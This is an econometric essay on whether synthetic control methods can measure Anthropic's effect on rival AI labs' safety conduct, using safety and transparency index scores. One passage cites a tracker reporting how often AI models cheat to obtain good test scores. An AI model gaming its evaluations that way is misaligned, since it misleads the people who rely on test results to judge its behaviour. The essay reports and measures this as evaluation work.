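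The spillover into Nevada looks huge partly because Nevada was small. In 1990 it had about 1.2 million people and California had about 30 million, so an extra 27 packs per Nevadan is only about one pack per Californian. A response too small to notice in a large unit's figures can therefore badly distort a small donor's. This is a reason for caution about using Cohere as a donor. If a few of Anthropic's would-be customers or recruits had gone to Cohere instead, the loss would have barely affected Anthropic, but the gain could have been significant for Cohere, a much smaller company.

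### An effect that moves every lab equally

Researchers could study California's neighbours because 37 other states seemed unaffected by the tax. No frontier developer is clearly unaffected by Anthropic, and Cao and Dowd show why researchers can't estimate the effects on every developer from the gaps between developers without further assumptions.

Start by building a synthetic control for every lab out of the others, as if each in turn were the treated one. Let $b_{ij}$ be the weight of lab *j* in the blend for lab *i*. A lab gets no weight in its own blend, and the weights in each blend add up to one. Each lab then has a gap, its own outcome minus its blend. If we ignore noise, the treatment changes the gap for lab *i* by

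$$g_i = \alpha_i - \sum_{j \neq i} b_{ij}\,\alpha_j$$

With *N* labs there are *N* of these equations and *N* unknown effects, but the equations have no unique solution. If every effect were larger by the same amount *c*, the first term in each equation would rise by *c*. The sum would also rise by *c*, because the weights add up to one, so every lab's gap would stay the same.

In matrix form, the equations are $g = (I - B)\,\alpha$, where *B* holds the weights and *I* is the identity matrix. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent equations it contains. When all the effects are equal, every gap is zero, so $I - B$ has a rank of at most *N* − 1, one less than the researcher needs.

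A pure donor's effect is zero by definition, which rules out adding *c* to every effect in the list. If each affected lab may have its own effect of any size, at least one pure donor is necessary to determine the effects.

One is also enough if the blends connect all the labs. If a set of effects changes no gap, each lab's effect must equal the weighted average of the effects on the labs in its blend. For the lab with the largest effect, this is possible only if every lab in its blend has an equally large effect, since any smaller one would lower the average. The same argument applies to the labs in their blends, and so on. If these chains lead from each lab to every other, only effects that are equal across all labs can leave every gap unchanged.

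With so few AI developers, the chains of donors might not connect them all. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI might match each other so well that each is the other's only donor, and the same might be true of Mistral and Cohere. An equal effect on Anthropic and OpenAI would then be undetectable even if Cohere were known to be unaffected, because no blend links Cohere to either of them.

### Three labs

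Cao and Dowd illustrate the problem with one treated unit and two others. If the treatment affects both of the others equally, by *s*, the three gaps change by

$$\alpha_1 - s, \qquad -w_2(\alpha_1 - s), \qquad -w_3(\alpha_1 - s)$$

Here $w_2$ and $w_3$ are the weights of the treated unit in the blends for the other two units. All three equations contain the same difference, $\alpha_1 - s$, so the data can identify that difference but not $\alpha_1$ or *s* separately.

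The next table uses invented effects on a safety score and sets all weights to one half, so each lab's gap changes by its own effect minus the average of the other two labs' effects.

| What happened | Effects on Anthropic, rival A and rival B | Changes in the three gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Both rivals follow Anthropic's example | +10, +6, +6 | +4, −2, −2 |
| Anthropic improves alone | +4, 0, 0 | +4, −2, −2 |
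| Anthropic stays the same and both rivals get worse | 0, −4, −4 | +4, −2, −2 |
| Only rival A follows | +10, +6, 0 | +7, +1, −8 |

The first row fits the view of Anthropic's admirers, and the third fits the argument that an extra competitor makes the others more careless. These two views conflict on whether Anthropic has been good for the industry, but they predict identical data. Only the last row is different. If the researcher knows that rival B is unaffected, +10 and +6 are the only effects on the other two labs that produce that row's gaps.

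The estimates are then correct only if rival B is pure. Suppose the first row is true and a researcher wrongly assumes that B was unaffected. The only list that fits is +4, 0 and 0, which is the truth with B's spillover of 6 subtracted from every entry. Whenever a single donor is wrongly assumed to be pure and the blends connect all the labs, every entry is off by that donor's spillover. The wrong answer fits the data as well as the right one, so no test based on the gaps can catch the mistake.

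### What can replace a pure donor

A researcher without a pure donor can still estimate the effects by assuming something about how they are distributed. In an example from Cao and Dowd, every unit is affected, but the spillover shrinks with distance at a known rate:

$$\alpha_j = b\,e^{-d_j}$$

The distance $d_j$ between unit *j* and the treated unit is known, so all the spillovers depend on a single unknown, *b*. Since the distances differ, the spillovers can't all be equal unless they are zero. This rules out the pattern we otherwise couldn't detect. If every donor were equally distant, the spillovers could all be equal without being zero, and we again couldn't detect them.

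They tried this on the cigarette data, using the distance from each state's centre to California's. In most years *b* was clearly above zero, which suggests that nearer states gained more sales. They present this only as an illustration, because the assumption is strong and debatable.

Distance needn't be geographical. One applied study that Cao and Dowd list examined how a 2020 election in the Malaysian state of Sabah spread COVID-19 to other districts. One version of its analysis assumed that each district's exposure was proportional to its number of air passengers. For AI labs, the counterpart might be the number of researchers who had offers from both companies, or the share of customers who used both. The researcher would have to fix these figures before looking at the outcomes, and would need a good reason to think that they determine how safety practices spread.

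The assumed proportions then take the place of the pure donor, and can mislead in the same way. Suppose that both rivals in the table improved by 6 points and Anthropic by 10, but the researcher assumes that rival A responds twice as strongly as rival B. The only solution is then that Anthropic improved by 4 points and neither rival responded. The fit is again perfect, but the researcher, despite allowing for spillovers, has missed a 6-point improvement at both rivals.

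### Industry-wide gains and industry-wide acceleration

A safety improvement that reaches all labs equally therefore doesn't show up in a comparison among them. This makes the "race to the top" hard to test, since complete success would look roughly like that. The next table uses the invented +10 for Anthropic and varies how far two rivals follow, with each rival given a weight of one half in the blend.

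| How far the rivals follow | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Average gain of the three | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | +10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | +10 |
| Partly | +10 | +6 | +4 | 6.7 | +5 |
| Completely | +10 | +10 | +10 | 10 | 0 |

As the benefit to the industry triples, the estimated effect falls to zero. A researcher who reported the last row as a failed policy would be wrong, because that is where the policy helped the industry most. But the estimate would also be zero if the policy had changed nothing anywhere, so Anthropic's defenders can't cite it as evidence of success either.

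The same problem arises when testing the claim that Anthropic speeds up the race. Suppose its move to frontier releases shortened the time between major models by four months at Anthropic, three at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Using the same blend, the estimated speedup at Anthropic would be only a month and a half. If the time shortened by four months at all three labs, the estimate would be zero, even though this case should worry critics most.

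The method fails here because it cancels any shock that moves every unit by the same amount, which is otherwise one of its main strengths. In the factor model, $\delta_t$ stands for these shocks, and weights that add up to one cancel it completely, so the researcher doesn't need to know what the shock was or how large it was. But an equal spillover on every lab has the same form as $\delta_t$, so the weights cancel it too. The spillover would still appear in each lab's own record as a rise in safety testing, but there it would look just like the effect of a new law or a public scandal.

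The effect can also disappear from the estimate when the changes aren't equal in points. In the example with three donors, suppose a policy raises everyone's score by 20 percent. The lab goes from 50 to 60, and the rivals go from 60, 45 and 32.5 to 72, 54 and 39. The blend of those new scores is also 60, so the estimated effect is zero again. The same happens with any equal percentage change at every company, as long as the blend would match the lab's score without the treatment.

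More dates, more accurate scores or more rivals would not solve this, unless one of the added rivals were unaffected by the treatment. Switching to another method that only compares labs with each other would not solve it either. Difference-in-differences, for example, subtracts the comparison units' average change from the treated unit's change, so it also removes any change they share.

With enough clean data and connected blends, the gaps could still show differences between the effects. In the middle row of the table, they would show that Anthropic gained 4 points more than OpenAI, and that OpenAI gained 2 points more than Google DeepMind. Those differences might help someone choose which lab to work for, but they don't show whether Google DeepMind gained 4 points, gained nothing or became less safe.

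## Measuring conduct and matching it before the treatment

A researcher needs the same outcome measured for Anthropic and its rivals on many dates before the treatment, even to estimate only how the effects differ between labs. Few published series come close to meeting this requirement. The best candidates are two indexes of company conduct, an index of model capability, and the delay between a model's release and its safety report.

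### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. Its staff collect the evidence, and a panel of outside experts grades each company in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The overall score is the simple average of the six, on the American grading scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The scores below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index 2024*, *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, and from the newest edition, published in July 2026.

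| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba | | | 0.98 | 0.87 |
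| Mistral | | | | 0.33 |

The scale has changed between editions, going from 42 indicators to 33, then 35, then 37. The institute stopped counting carbon offsets after the 2024 edition, and in 2026 it added indicators for serious incidents and military use. Reviewers criticized Anthropic's military work, so a change in its score after it rewrote its policy in February 2026 could come from the new indicators rather than the rewrite.

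Reviewers also choose how much each indicator counts within a domain, and the panel changes. Only four people sat on all three of the 2024, summer 2025 and summer 2026 panels. Zhipu's score fell 0.49 points in seven months and rose 0.50 in the next five. Its conduct probably did not worsen and recover that much, which suggests how much noise the weighting and the panel changes create.

The index also rewards practices that Anthropic introduced. One of its six domains grades safety frameworks, which Anthropic was the first to publish, in 2023, so adopting a framework raises a company's score almost by definition. The overlap is worse for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework, because the reviewers grade the rewrite itself. The Future of Life Institute advises Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments". Anthropic's framework grade still rose from C+ to B- after the rewrite,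 so the weaker commitment apparently didn't decide the grade. A researcher could leave this domain out and average the other five.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's index, which began in October 2023, scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports top scores of 47 to 54 among the first ten companies. The second edition, in May 2024, covered 14 developers, and the third, in December 2025, covered 13.

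The eight developers scored in both of the first two editions gained 19 points on average, but OpenAI gained one and AI21 Labs gained 50. Some of the increase probably came from a change in procedure, since in 2024 the companies submitted the information themselves. For the third edition, Stanford changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the average fell from 58 to 40 and Meta's score from 60 to 31. If the new standards had lowered every company's score by the same number of points, the weights would cancel the change, but there is no reason to expect that they did.

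Anthropic's record has a further break. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists it among the six companies whose reports Stanford's team had to prepare. A company that explains its own disclosures may well score higher than one whose disclosures outsiders have to find.

This index overlaps less with Anthropic's policy because it covers disclosure in general, such as the sources of training data. It is therefore a cleaner outcome but a less relevant one, since a company could disclose a great deal about a model it had barely tested.

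Its coverage is a bigger problem, because only AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in all three editions. Cohere is the only usable donor for the 2023 policy that has a record from before the policy. It was in the first edition but not the other two, and the AI Safety Index has never included it, so neither index shows how Cohere's conduct changed after the policy.

### Capability scores and late safety reports

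The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. Epoch AI, the research organization that runs it, adds models as results arrive, so the series has a date for every release rather than every edition. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Scores change slightly when Epoch recalculates the scale. OpenAI's o1, for instance, scores 142.3 in one version and 142.7 in a later one.

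The index doesn't count safety practices, so it is useless for judging a safety policy. But it is well suited to testing whether Anthropic's move to frontier releases sped up its rivals.

Nobody seems to publish a regular series of delays between releases and safety reports, but anyone can compile one from the dates. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card, its summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month and said it would not publish a separate safety report, because the model was not at the frontier. The researcher has to decide whether a preview counts as a release and what delay to assign when no report appears. The delay also doesn't measure a report's quality, since a company can publish a thin report on time. But this outcome doesn't favour Anthropic by construction, since OpenAI published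 a long safety report with GPT-4 before Anthropic had published one for Claude.

A fifth series may become useful later. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, has launched a tracker that covers 17 tests of model behavior, including how often models cheat to get a good score. It has results for only one date so far, and it measures the models' behavior, not the companies' conduct.

### How many measurements precede each treatment

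The next table counts the measurements of Anthropic before each candidate treatment. The last two rows count Anthropic's main public releases, so they are upper limits on the number of measurements.

| Series | Founding, 2021 | Scaling policy, September 2023 | Frontier releases, March 2024 | Policy rewrite, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Transparency index | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 3, on two scales |
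| Capabilities index | 0 | 2 | 3 | About 12 |
| Delay of safety reports | 0 | 2 | 3 | About 12 |

There are no measurements from before the founding because Anthropic did not yet exist. Counting one measurement before the 2023 policy is generous, because Stanford published its first edition a few weeks after the policy, though it must have gathered some of the evidence earlier. If the frontier treatment is moved back to April 2023 to allow for early reactions by rivals, only one release precedes it, the first public version of Claude.

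The 2026 rewrite is the only treatment that comes after several measurements of conduct. Five rivals have scores in all three earlier editions of the AI Safety Index: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Zhipu.

### The bias bound

With so few dates, a close match may come from noise, a problem that statisticians call overfitting. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller derived the formal limit, or bound, on the resulting bias in 2010. In slightly simplified notation, it is

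$$|\text{bias}| \le C \cdot \frac{\bar\lambda^2 F}{\xi} \cdot J^{1/p} \cdot \max\left\{ \frac{\bar m}{T_0^{\,1-1/p}},\ \frac{\bar\sigma}{\sqrt{T_0}} \right\}$$

*F* is the number of unobserved factors, which are kinds of common shock that affect the units with unmeasured strengths. *J* is the number of donors, and $T_0$ is the number of dates before the treatment. $\bar\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise, and $\bar m$ is a similar measure that gives more weight to rare, large disturbances. $\bar\lambda$ is the largest possible size of a common shock, and $\xi$ measures how much the different kinds of shock varied separately before the treatment. *p* is an even number, such as 4, and *C* depends only on *p*.

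The bound grows with the amount of noise, the number of donors and the number of factors, and it shrinks with the number of pre-treatment dates. If the noise is normally distributed and *p* is 4, the maximum equals the term with $\bar\sigma$ when there are at least three dates, so the bound is proportional to $J^{1/4}/\sqrt{T_0}$. The next table compares this quantity across studies.

| Study | Dates before the treatment | Donors | $J^{1/4}/\sqrt{T_0}$ |
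|---|---|---|---|
| California's tobacco law | 19 | 38 | 0.57 |
| German reunification | About 30 | 16 | 0.37 |
| Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, AI Safety Index | 3 | 5 | 0.86 |

All else equal, Anthropic's bound would be 1.5 times California's and 2.4 times West Germany's. The small donor pool partly makes up for having only three dates, so the bound is less bad than one might expect.

A safety score is noisier than cigarette sales or GDP because it averages over a handful of reviewers, whereas those are totals over millions of people, whose individual quirks mostly cancel out. The bound is proportional to $\bar\sigma$, so doubling the noise increases it as much as losing three quarters of the dates.

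If there are more factors, or kinds of shock, than dates, the data can't separate them, $\xi$ is zero, and the formula gives no limit. Three editions can separate at most three kinds of shock, but AI labs can face at least four: chip shortages, new laws, public scandals and pressure from investors.

The bound also holds only when the fit is close. Abadie warns that with a poor fit, a large bias can remain however many dates there are. But a close fit isn't enough, because according to Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida, a close match to a very volatile series is probably overfitting, especially over a short period.

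### Matching on a single date

In the extreme case, there is only one measurement date before the treatment, as with the transparency index and the move to frontier releases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab scored 50 before its treatment and four rivals scored as follows.

| Rival | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 |
| B | 30 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 55 |
| D | 40 | 42 |

An equal blend of A and B matches the lab exactly before the treatment and predicts a score of 70 afterwards. An equal blend of C and D also matches exactly but predicts 48.5. If the lab then scores 60, the first blend implies that the treatment lowered its score by 10 points, while the second implies that it raised the score by 11.5. Other exact matches predict every score in between, such as 54.7 for one third of A and two thirds of D, and the data give no reason to prefer any of these blends.

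A second date can rule out some of these blends. Suppose that a year earlier the lab scored 46, A and B scored 60 and 32, and C and D scored 70 and 50. The blend of A and B would still match, but the blend of C and D would miss by 14 points. Half A and half B is the only blend of the four that fits both dates in this example, though such a clear result is unusual.

Matching $T_0$ dates with weights that add up to one means solving $T_0 + 1$ equations for *J* unknown weights. With more donors than equations, there will usually be either no exact match or infinitely many. Even the famous California study had this problem, with 38 donors and only 20 such equations. It helps that states' cigarette sales followed different paths for many years, because noise rarely resembles a long trend. Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida confirm this in simulations where units follow different long-run trends and the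 method puts most of the weight on the donor that shares the treated unit's trend.

Capability scores also have a strong trend, but all the leading labs share it. Any weighted average of the other labs' scores rises roughly as fast as the treated lab's, so matching the trend does little to identify the right weights.

### When the lab outscores every rival

For some outcomes, by contrast, no blend of donors fits, because an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. The values that weighted averages of the donors can reach form their convex hull, which for a single score is the range from the lowest donor to the highest.

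Anthropic has scored outside that range in every edition of the AI Safety Index. It led the best rival by 0.58 points in December 2024, 0.54 in July 2025 and 0.36 in December 2025. If these three editions are weighted equally, the closest blend of rivals is OpenAI alone, which falls short of Anthropic by 0.81, 0.54 and 0.36 points in those editions. In July 2026 OpenAI was 0.38 behind. A researcher who attributed that gap to the February rewrite would be crediting the rewrite with a lead that was already 0.36 two months before it.

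West Germany was also outside the convex hull of its donors, but their weighted average differed from its GDP per head by only 0.04 percent. OpenAI's score differs from Anthropic's by 13 to 38 percent, which is probably too much for a synthetic control.

With several measures, a lab can be within its rivals' range on each one and still not match any weighted average of those rivals. Suppose one rival scores 80 for testing and 20 for openness, and another scores 20 and 80. A lab that scores 70 on both is within both ranges, but its scores add up to 140, and the scores of any weighted average of the two rivals add up to 100.

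Delays also have a lower limit of zero. If Anthropic publishes every safety report on release day, a blend of rivals can match its delay only if every rival in the blend also publishes on release day, because no rival can have a negative delay to offset another's late report.

Other outcomes are easier to match. Meta scored higher than Anthropic in the first two editions of the transparency index. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable in capability on the Epoch index. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's test found cheating rates of 0.8 percent for Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's models and 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7, so a blend of the other two could match Anthropic's rate. The hull is mainly an obstacle for overall safety conduct, which is unfortunately the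 outcome people argue about most. A blend of rivals approximates a careful lab less closely the further ahead of them that lab is.

### Changes in place of levels

A common remedy is to match changes in the scores and ignore the permanent gap between the lab and the blend. The researcher subtracts each company's pre-period average from all its scores, then looks for a blend whose scores rise and fall with the lab's. This assumes that the gap would have stayed constant without the treatment.

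The remedy needs scores from at least two dates. With only one, each company's score equals its own average, so every deviation is zero and any set of weights fits perfectly.

The AI Safety Index has three dates before the 2026 rewrite, enough to try the method if we treat the editions as comparable. The next table gives the deviations for Anthropic and two possible donors. The estimated effect is Anthropic's deviation in July 2026 minus the donor's.

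| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Estimated effect of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −0.35 | +0.16 | +0.19 | +0.18 | |
| Meta | −0.29 | +0.12 | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.20 |
| xAI | −0.30 | +0.18 | +0.12 | −0.40 | +0.58 |

Meta and xAI both track Anthropic to within 0.07 points in all three earlier editions. Comparing Anthropic with Meta suggests that the rewrite made Anthropic's conduct 0.20 points worse, while comparing it with xAI suggests an improvement of 0.58 points, which is more than the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI.

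Using all five rivals allows exact matches, but their estimates also differ. A blend of 42 percent xAI, 39 percent Meta and 19 percent OpenAI matches Anthropic's three deviations exactly and gives an estimated effect of +0.13. A blend of 71 percent xAI and 24 percent OpenAI, with the rest from Zhipu, also matches them exactly but gives an estimate of +0.38. Every exact match gives at least 42 percent of the weight to xAI, and the estimates are positive mostly because xAI's score fell sharply.

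That collapse may have little to do with anything that would have happened to Anthropic. xAI failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the index began, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the indicators. Meta is a doubtful donor because it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all underwent something like the treatment. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that all three had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

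The assumption of a constant gap also looks wrong for OpenAI, which cut Anthropic's lead over it by more than half in the year before the rewrite. Some of that narrowing may reflect the grading scale, since a company with low grades can improve by publishing documents that its rivals already have, while a leader has fewer easy gains left.

### Other predictors

A researcher can match other traits as well as earlier scores. West Germany's blend also matched trade, schooling and investment. Abadie argues that such predictors matter because any trait left out of the match counts as unobserved. Each omission therefore increases *F* in the bound.

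For an AI lab, the predictors could include its number of staff, its dependence on outside investors, whether it publishes its models' weights, and whether it had a written commitment to halt development. All of them must date from before the treatment. They are easier to find than old safety scores, and data on founding dates and funding rounds are much less noisy than grades.

It is hard to decide how much weight to give each characteristic. The usual procedure splits the pre-treatment period into one part for fitting and one for checking, which with three editions means two dates and one. In practice the researcher would have to rely on judgment, and the choice can change the result. xAI resembles Anthropic in being a young company that depends on outside money, so a researcher who puts more weight on finance will lean towards xAI and a positive effect. Putting more weight on commitments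 will favour Meta, which like Anthropic had a written commitment to halt, and lead towards a negative effect.

Predictors work best when the outcome moves steadily. A single GDP average was enough for West Germany because rich countries' economies tend to move together. AI labs' scores have shown little sign of moving together so far. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta gained 0.22 points and xAI lost 0.52.

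### Several outcomes at once

Liyang Sun, Eli Ben-Michael and Avi Feller suggest another way to handle a short pre-period in *Using Multiple Outcomes to Improve the Synthetic Control Method* (2023). They fit one set of weights to all the outcomes together, or to their average, whereas researchers usually fit separate weights for each outcome. A donor that matches the treated unit on one noisy series by luck is unlikely to match it on several. If the same unobserved factors drive every outcome, using *K* outcomes on $T_0$ dates can limit overfitting roughly as much as using one outcome on *K* times as many dates.

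The AI Safety Index grades six domains, so three editions provide 18 grades per company. Subtracting each domain's average leaves 12 independent numbers to match, using five weights of which only four can be chosen freely because they must add up to one. An accidental exact match is therefore very unlikely, and a bad blend would show up as a poor fit. This improves on using the overall scores, where exact matches were easy to find but disagreed with one another.

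Averaging the outcomes doesn't help here, because the institute's overall score is already the average of the six domains. Matching the level of each domain separately doesn't solve the convex hull problem either, because Anthropic had the highest grade, or tied for it, in all six in December 2025.

The gain also depends on the noise in one domain being separate from the noise in the others. Many of the same reviewers grade several domains in the same few weeks, and a reviewer who distrusts a company may mark it down everywhere. If the noise in any two domains has a correlation of $\rho$, then *K* domains are worth only

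$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With six domains and an invented correlation of 0.5, that is 1.7, so three editions would be worth about five dates instead of 18. Letter grades lose some more, since the steps between them are 0.3 or 0.4 points wide.

The same factors also may not drive all six domains. After the rewrite, Anthropic's grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+, while its grade for governance rose from B- to B. That may be noise, but a shortage of staff to run tests could easily affect risk assessment and not governance.

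Adding outcomes from other sources would make the noise more independent. Stanford's transparency index is the obvious choice, but only OpenAI, Google and Meta appear alongside Anthropic in every edition of both indexes, so the donor pool would shrink to three. The two indexes also overlap, since the institute used Stanford's 2024 scores as one of its own indicators that year.

### Scoring earlier conduct

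Instead of waiting for new editions, a researcher could have a panel grade every company for each quarter from early 2023 onwards. Safety policies, model reports and release announcements carry dates, and web archives preserve old versions. This would give twelve scores per company before the 2026 rewrite rather than three, which would halve the $1/\sqrt{T_0}$ term in the bound. The panel could also keep the indicators fixed and leave out those that Anthropic's policy was bound to affect.

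Twelve such scores would hold less information than twelve independent measurements, because a company that revises its policy once a year would get nearly the same grade for four quarters. The reviewers would also know what each company did later, and hiding the names wouldn't help much because the documents are well known.

The longer record, covering the twelve quarters before the rewrite, would also include Anthropic's earlier treatments: the 2023 policy, the move to frontier releases and the policy amendments of October 2024 and May 2025. If those changed Anthropic's conduct, the method would give more weight to rivals that happened to change at the same times, or that had copied Anthropic.

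## Testing a result with few firms and few dates

Even a blend that matched Anthropic closely for years would miss some of its later scores, so a researcher has to judge whether the gap after a treatment is larger than chance would produce. The usual standard errors fail because a single treated unit can't show how much its result might have varied. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated data with one treated unit, 100 untreated ones and no effect. A standard test gave false positives 84 percent of the time, when it should have done so 5 percent of the time.

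Researchers therefore judge the size of the gap from the donors or from earlier dates. Frontier AI labs are short of both.

### The placebo test across labs

In a placebo test, the researcher repeats the study for each donor as if it had been treated on the same date. Each donor gets its own blend, made from the other labs, and its own gap. If several untreated labs have gaps as large as the treated lab's, chance could easily explain the result.

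Some labs are hard to match even before the treatment, so their gaps would be large in any case. Abadie therefore recommends comparing each lab's typical error after the date with its typical error before:

$$r_j = \frac{R_j(\text{after})}{R_j(\text{before})}, \qquad R_j = \sqrt{\text{average of } \left(Y_{jt} - \hat{Y}^{N}_{jt}\right)^2}$$

The p-value is the share of all *J* + 1 labs whose ratio is at least as large as the treated lab's:

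$$p = \frac{1}{J+1} \sum_{j=1}^{J+1} \mathbf{1}\{r_j \ge r_1\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The count always includes the treated lab, so *p* can't fall below 1/(*J* + 1). With five rivals the lowest possible value is 1/6, or about 0.17, and with seven it is 1/8. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 rivals, and getting strictly below it takes at least 20.

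Lei and Sudijono (2024) point out in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* that the famous Basque and West German studies could not have reached 5 percent significance either. Each had 17 units, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/17, or 0.059. In the California study, California ranked first among 39 states, which gave a p-value of 0.026.

With five rivals for comparison, a placebo test can't give a p-value below 0.17, even if a policy doubled Anthropic's score overnight. A result that misses the 5 percent threshold is therefore no evidence that the policy had no effect. To show that it achieved nothing, a critic would need an estimate precise enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter, and a placebo test among six labs can't provide one.

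Lei and Sudijono propose a refinement that allows many more possible p-values. They compare the treated unit with every possible pair of donors, using blends built from the remaining units, and count how often the treated unit has the largest of the three ratios. But with six labs, each blend would have only three donors, and the guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate would still be one in six. The actual rate was often much lower in their simulations, but those simulations used samples of 30 states.

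### A placebo test on the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index has just enough scores to try the ordinary test on Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy. In the next table, a weighted average of the other five labs' scores is fitted to each lab's three earlier overall scores. The fit weights the dates equally and uses no other predictors. Errors are in index points.

| Lab | Best-fitting blend | Error before | Error in July 2026 | Ratio |
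|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 93% Meta, 7% Anthropic | 0.041 | 0.769 | 18.75 |
| Meta | 86% xAI, 14% Zhipu | 0.106 | 0.638 | 6.01 |
| Google DeepMind | 37% Anthropic, 34% Zhipu, 29% OpenAI | 0.032 | 0.067 | 2.09 |
| Zhipu | 94% Meta, 6% Google DeepMind | 0.365 | 0.478 | 1.31 |
| Anthropic | OpenAI alone | 0.599 | 0.380 | 0.63 |
| OpenAI | 63% Anthropic, 37% Meta | 0.200 | 0.110 | 0.55 |

Anthropic ranks fifth of six, so *p* is 5/6. Most of the ranking is unrelated to the rewrite. xAI is first because its score collapsed, and Meta is second largely because its blend is mostly xAI. Anthropic's ratio is low because no blend came close to its scores even before the rewrite. A real effect of a few tenths of a point would not show in this comparison.

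The ratio is useless if the synthetic control matches changes in the scores instead. The control can then fit Anthropic's earlier dates exactly, so the error before the rewrite is zero and the ratio is infinite. Anthropic would rank first or tie for first even if the rewrite had changed almost nothing.

### What a placebo would be for xAI or Meta

Abadie doubts that a placebo treatment always makes sense. In the West German study, he asks, "France would reunify with whom?" Among AI labs, whether a placebo makes sense depends on the treatment. Meta could have published a safety framework in September 2023, since it published one 17 months later. xAI had not released a model by September 2023, so a framework would have had little to govern.

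The 2026 rewrite is harder to test with placebos. xAI had no commitment to halt development, so it had nothing to weaken, and Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are poor placebos because they weakened or dropped theirs. A placebo for the founding would have to suppose that another group of researchers left OpenAI to start Meta, which is as odd as supposing that France reunified.

The p-value also assumes that every lab was equally likely to be treated. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic had a 60 percent chance of being the lab that published the first scaling policy. If the policy changed nothing and Anthropic's ratio was going to be the largest anyway, the treated lab would rank first 60 percent of the time, so the p-value would be 0.6 instead of 1/6. In Lei and Sudijono's reanalysis of California, the result could lose significance once states' chances differed from an equal share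 by a factor of about 1.4. Anthropic was founded by people worried about AI safety, so its chance of publishing first probably differed from an equal share by more than that.

Alvarez and colleagues describe a way to test a result without imagining placebo treatments. The researcher treats German reunification as fixed and the countries' economic shocks as random. The gap between France and its synthetic control then illustrates how large such gaps can be by chance.

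The test relies on a different assumption, that the treated unit varies about as much as the donors do. Figures for small states usually vary more than those for large ones, so the test finds too many effects in small treated states and too few in large ones. AI labs' scores also differ in how much they vary. Anthropic's score moved by no more than 0.03 points between editions after July 2025, while Zhipu's and xAI's each moved by half a point at least once. Judging Anthropic's score against those swings could easily hide a real change.

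### When the donors' gaps contain real effects

Spillovers add another problem, because the donors' gaps are supposed to show what happens without a treatment. In the earlier example where rival A follows Anthropic's improvement and rival B doesn't, the gaps were +7 for Anthropic, +1 for rival A and −8 for rival B. If the blends fitted equally well beforehand, rival B ranks first by size of gap, although it is the only lab the policy didn't affect. Rival B appears to have got worse because its blend consists of two labs that improved. Anthropic ranks second of three, which gives a p-value of 2/3.

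Abadie suggests counting only gaps in the expected direction, which would rank Anthropic first in this example. This often helps because a donor whose blend includes the treated lab tends to show a gap of the opposite sign, but it can't help when the spillovers are as large as the direct effect, since all the gaps then disappear.

Spillovers can also put Anthropic at the top of the ranking when it hasn't changed. If its policy made both rivals 4 points more careless and did nothing to Anthropic, Anthropic's gap would be +4 and each rival's would be −2. A high rank would still be some evidence that the policy had affected at least one lab, because a policy with no effect on any lab has no spillovers to distort the test. But it wouldn't show which lab had changed.

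### The test across dates

Cao and Dowd compare dates instead of labs, adapting a test that the econometrician Donald Andrews published in 2003. The researcher leaves out one date from before the treatment, fits the weights to the other pre-treatment dates, and squares the error on the omitted date. Repeating this for every pre-treatment date shows how large the errors are without treatment. The result is significant at 5 percent if the squared error after the treatment exceeds the 95th percentile of the pre-treatment squared errors.

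This method doesn't require Anthropic's scores to be as volatile as xAI's. But Cao and Dowd prove that it works only as the number of earlier dates grows without limit, and only if the errors behave the same way throughout.

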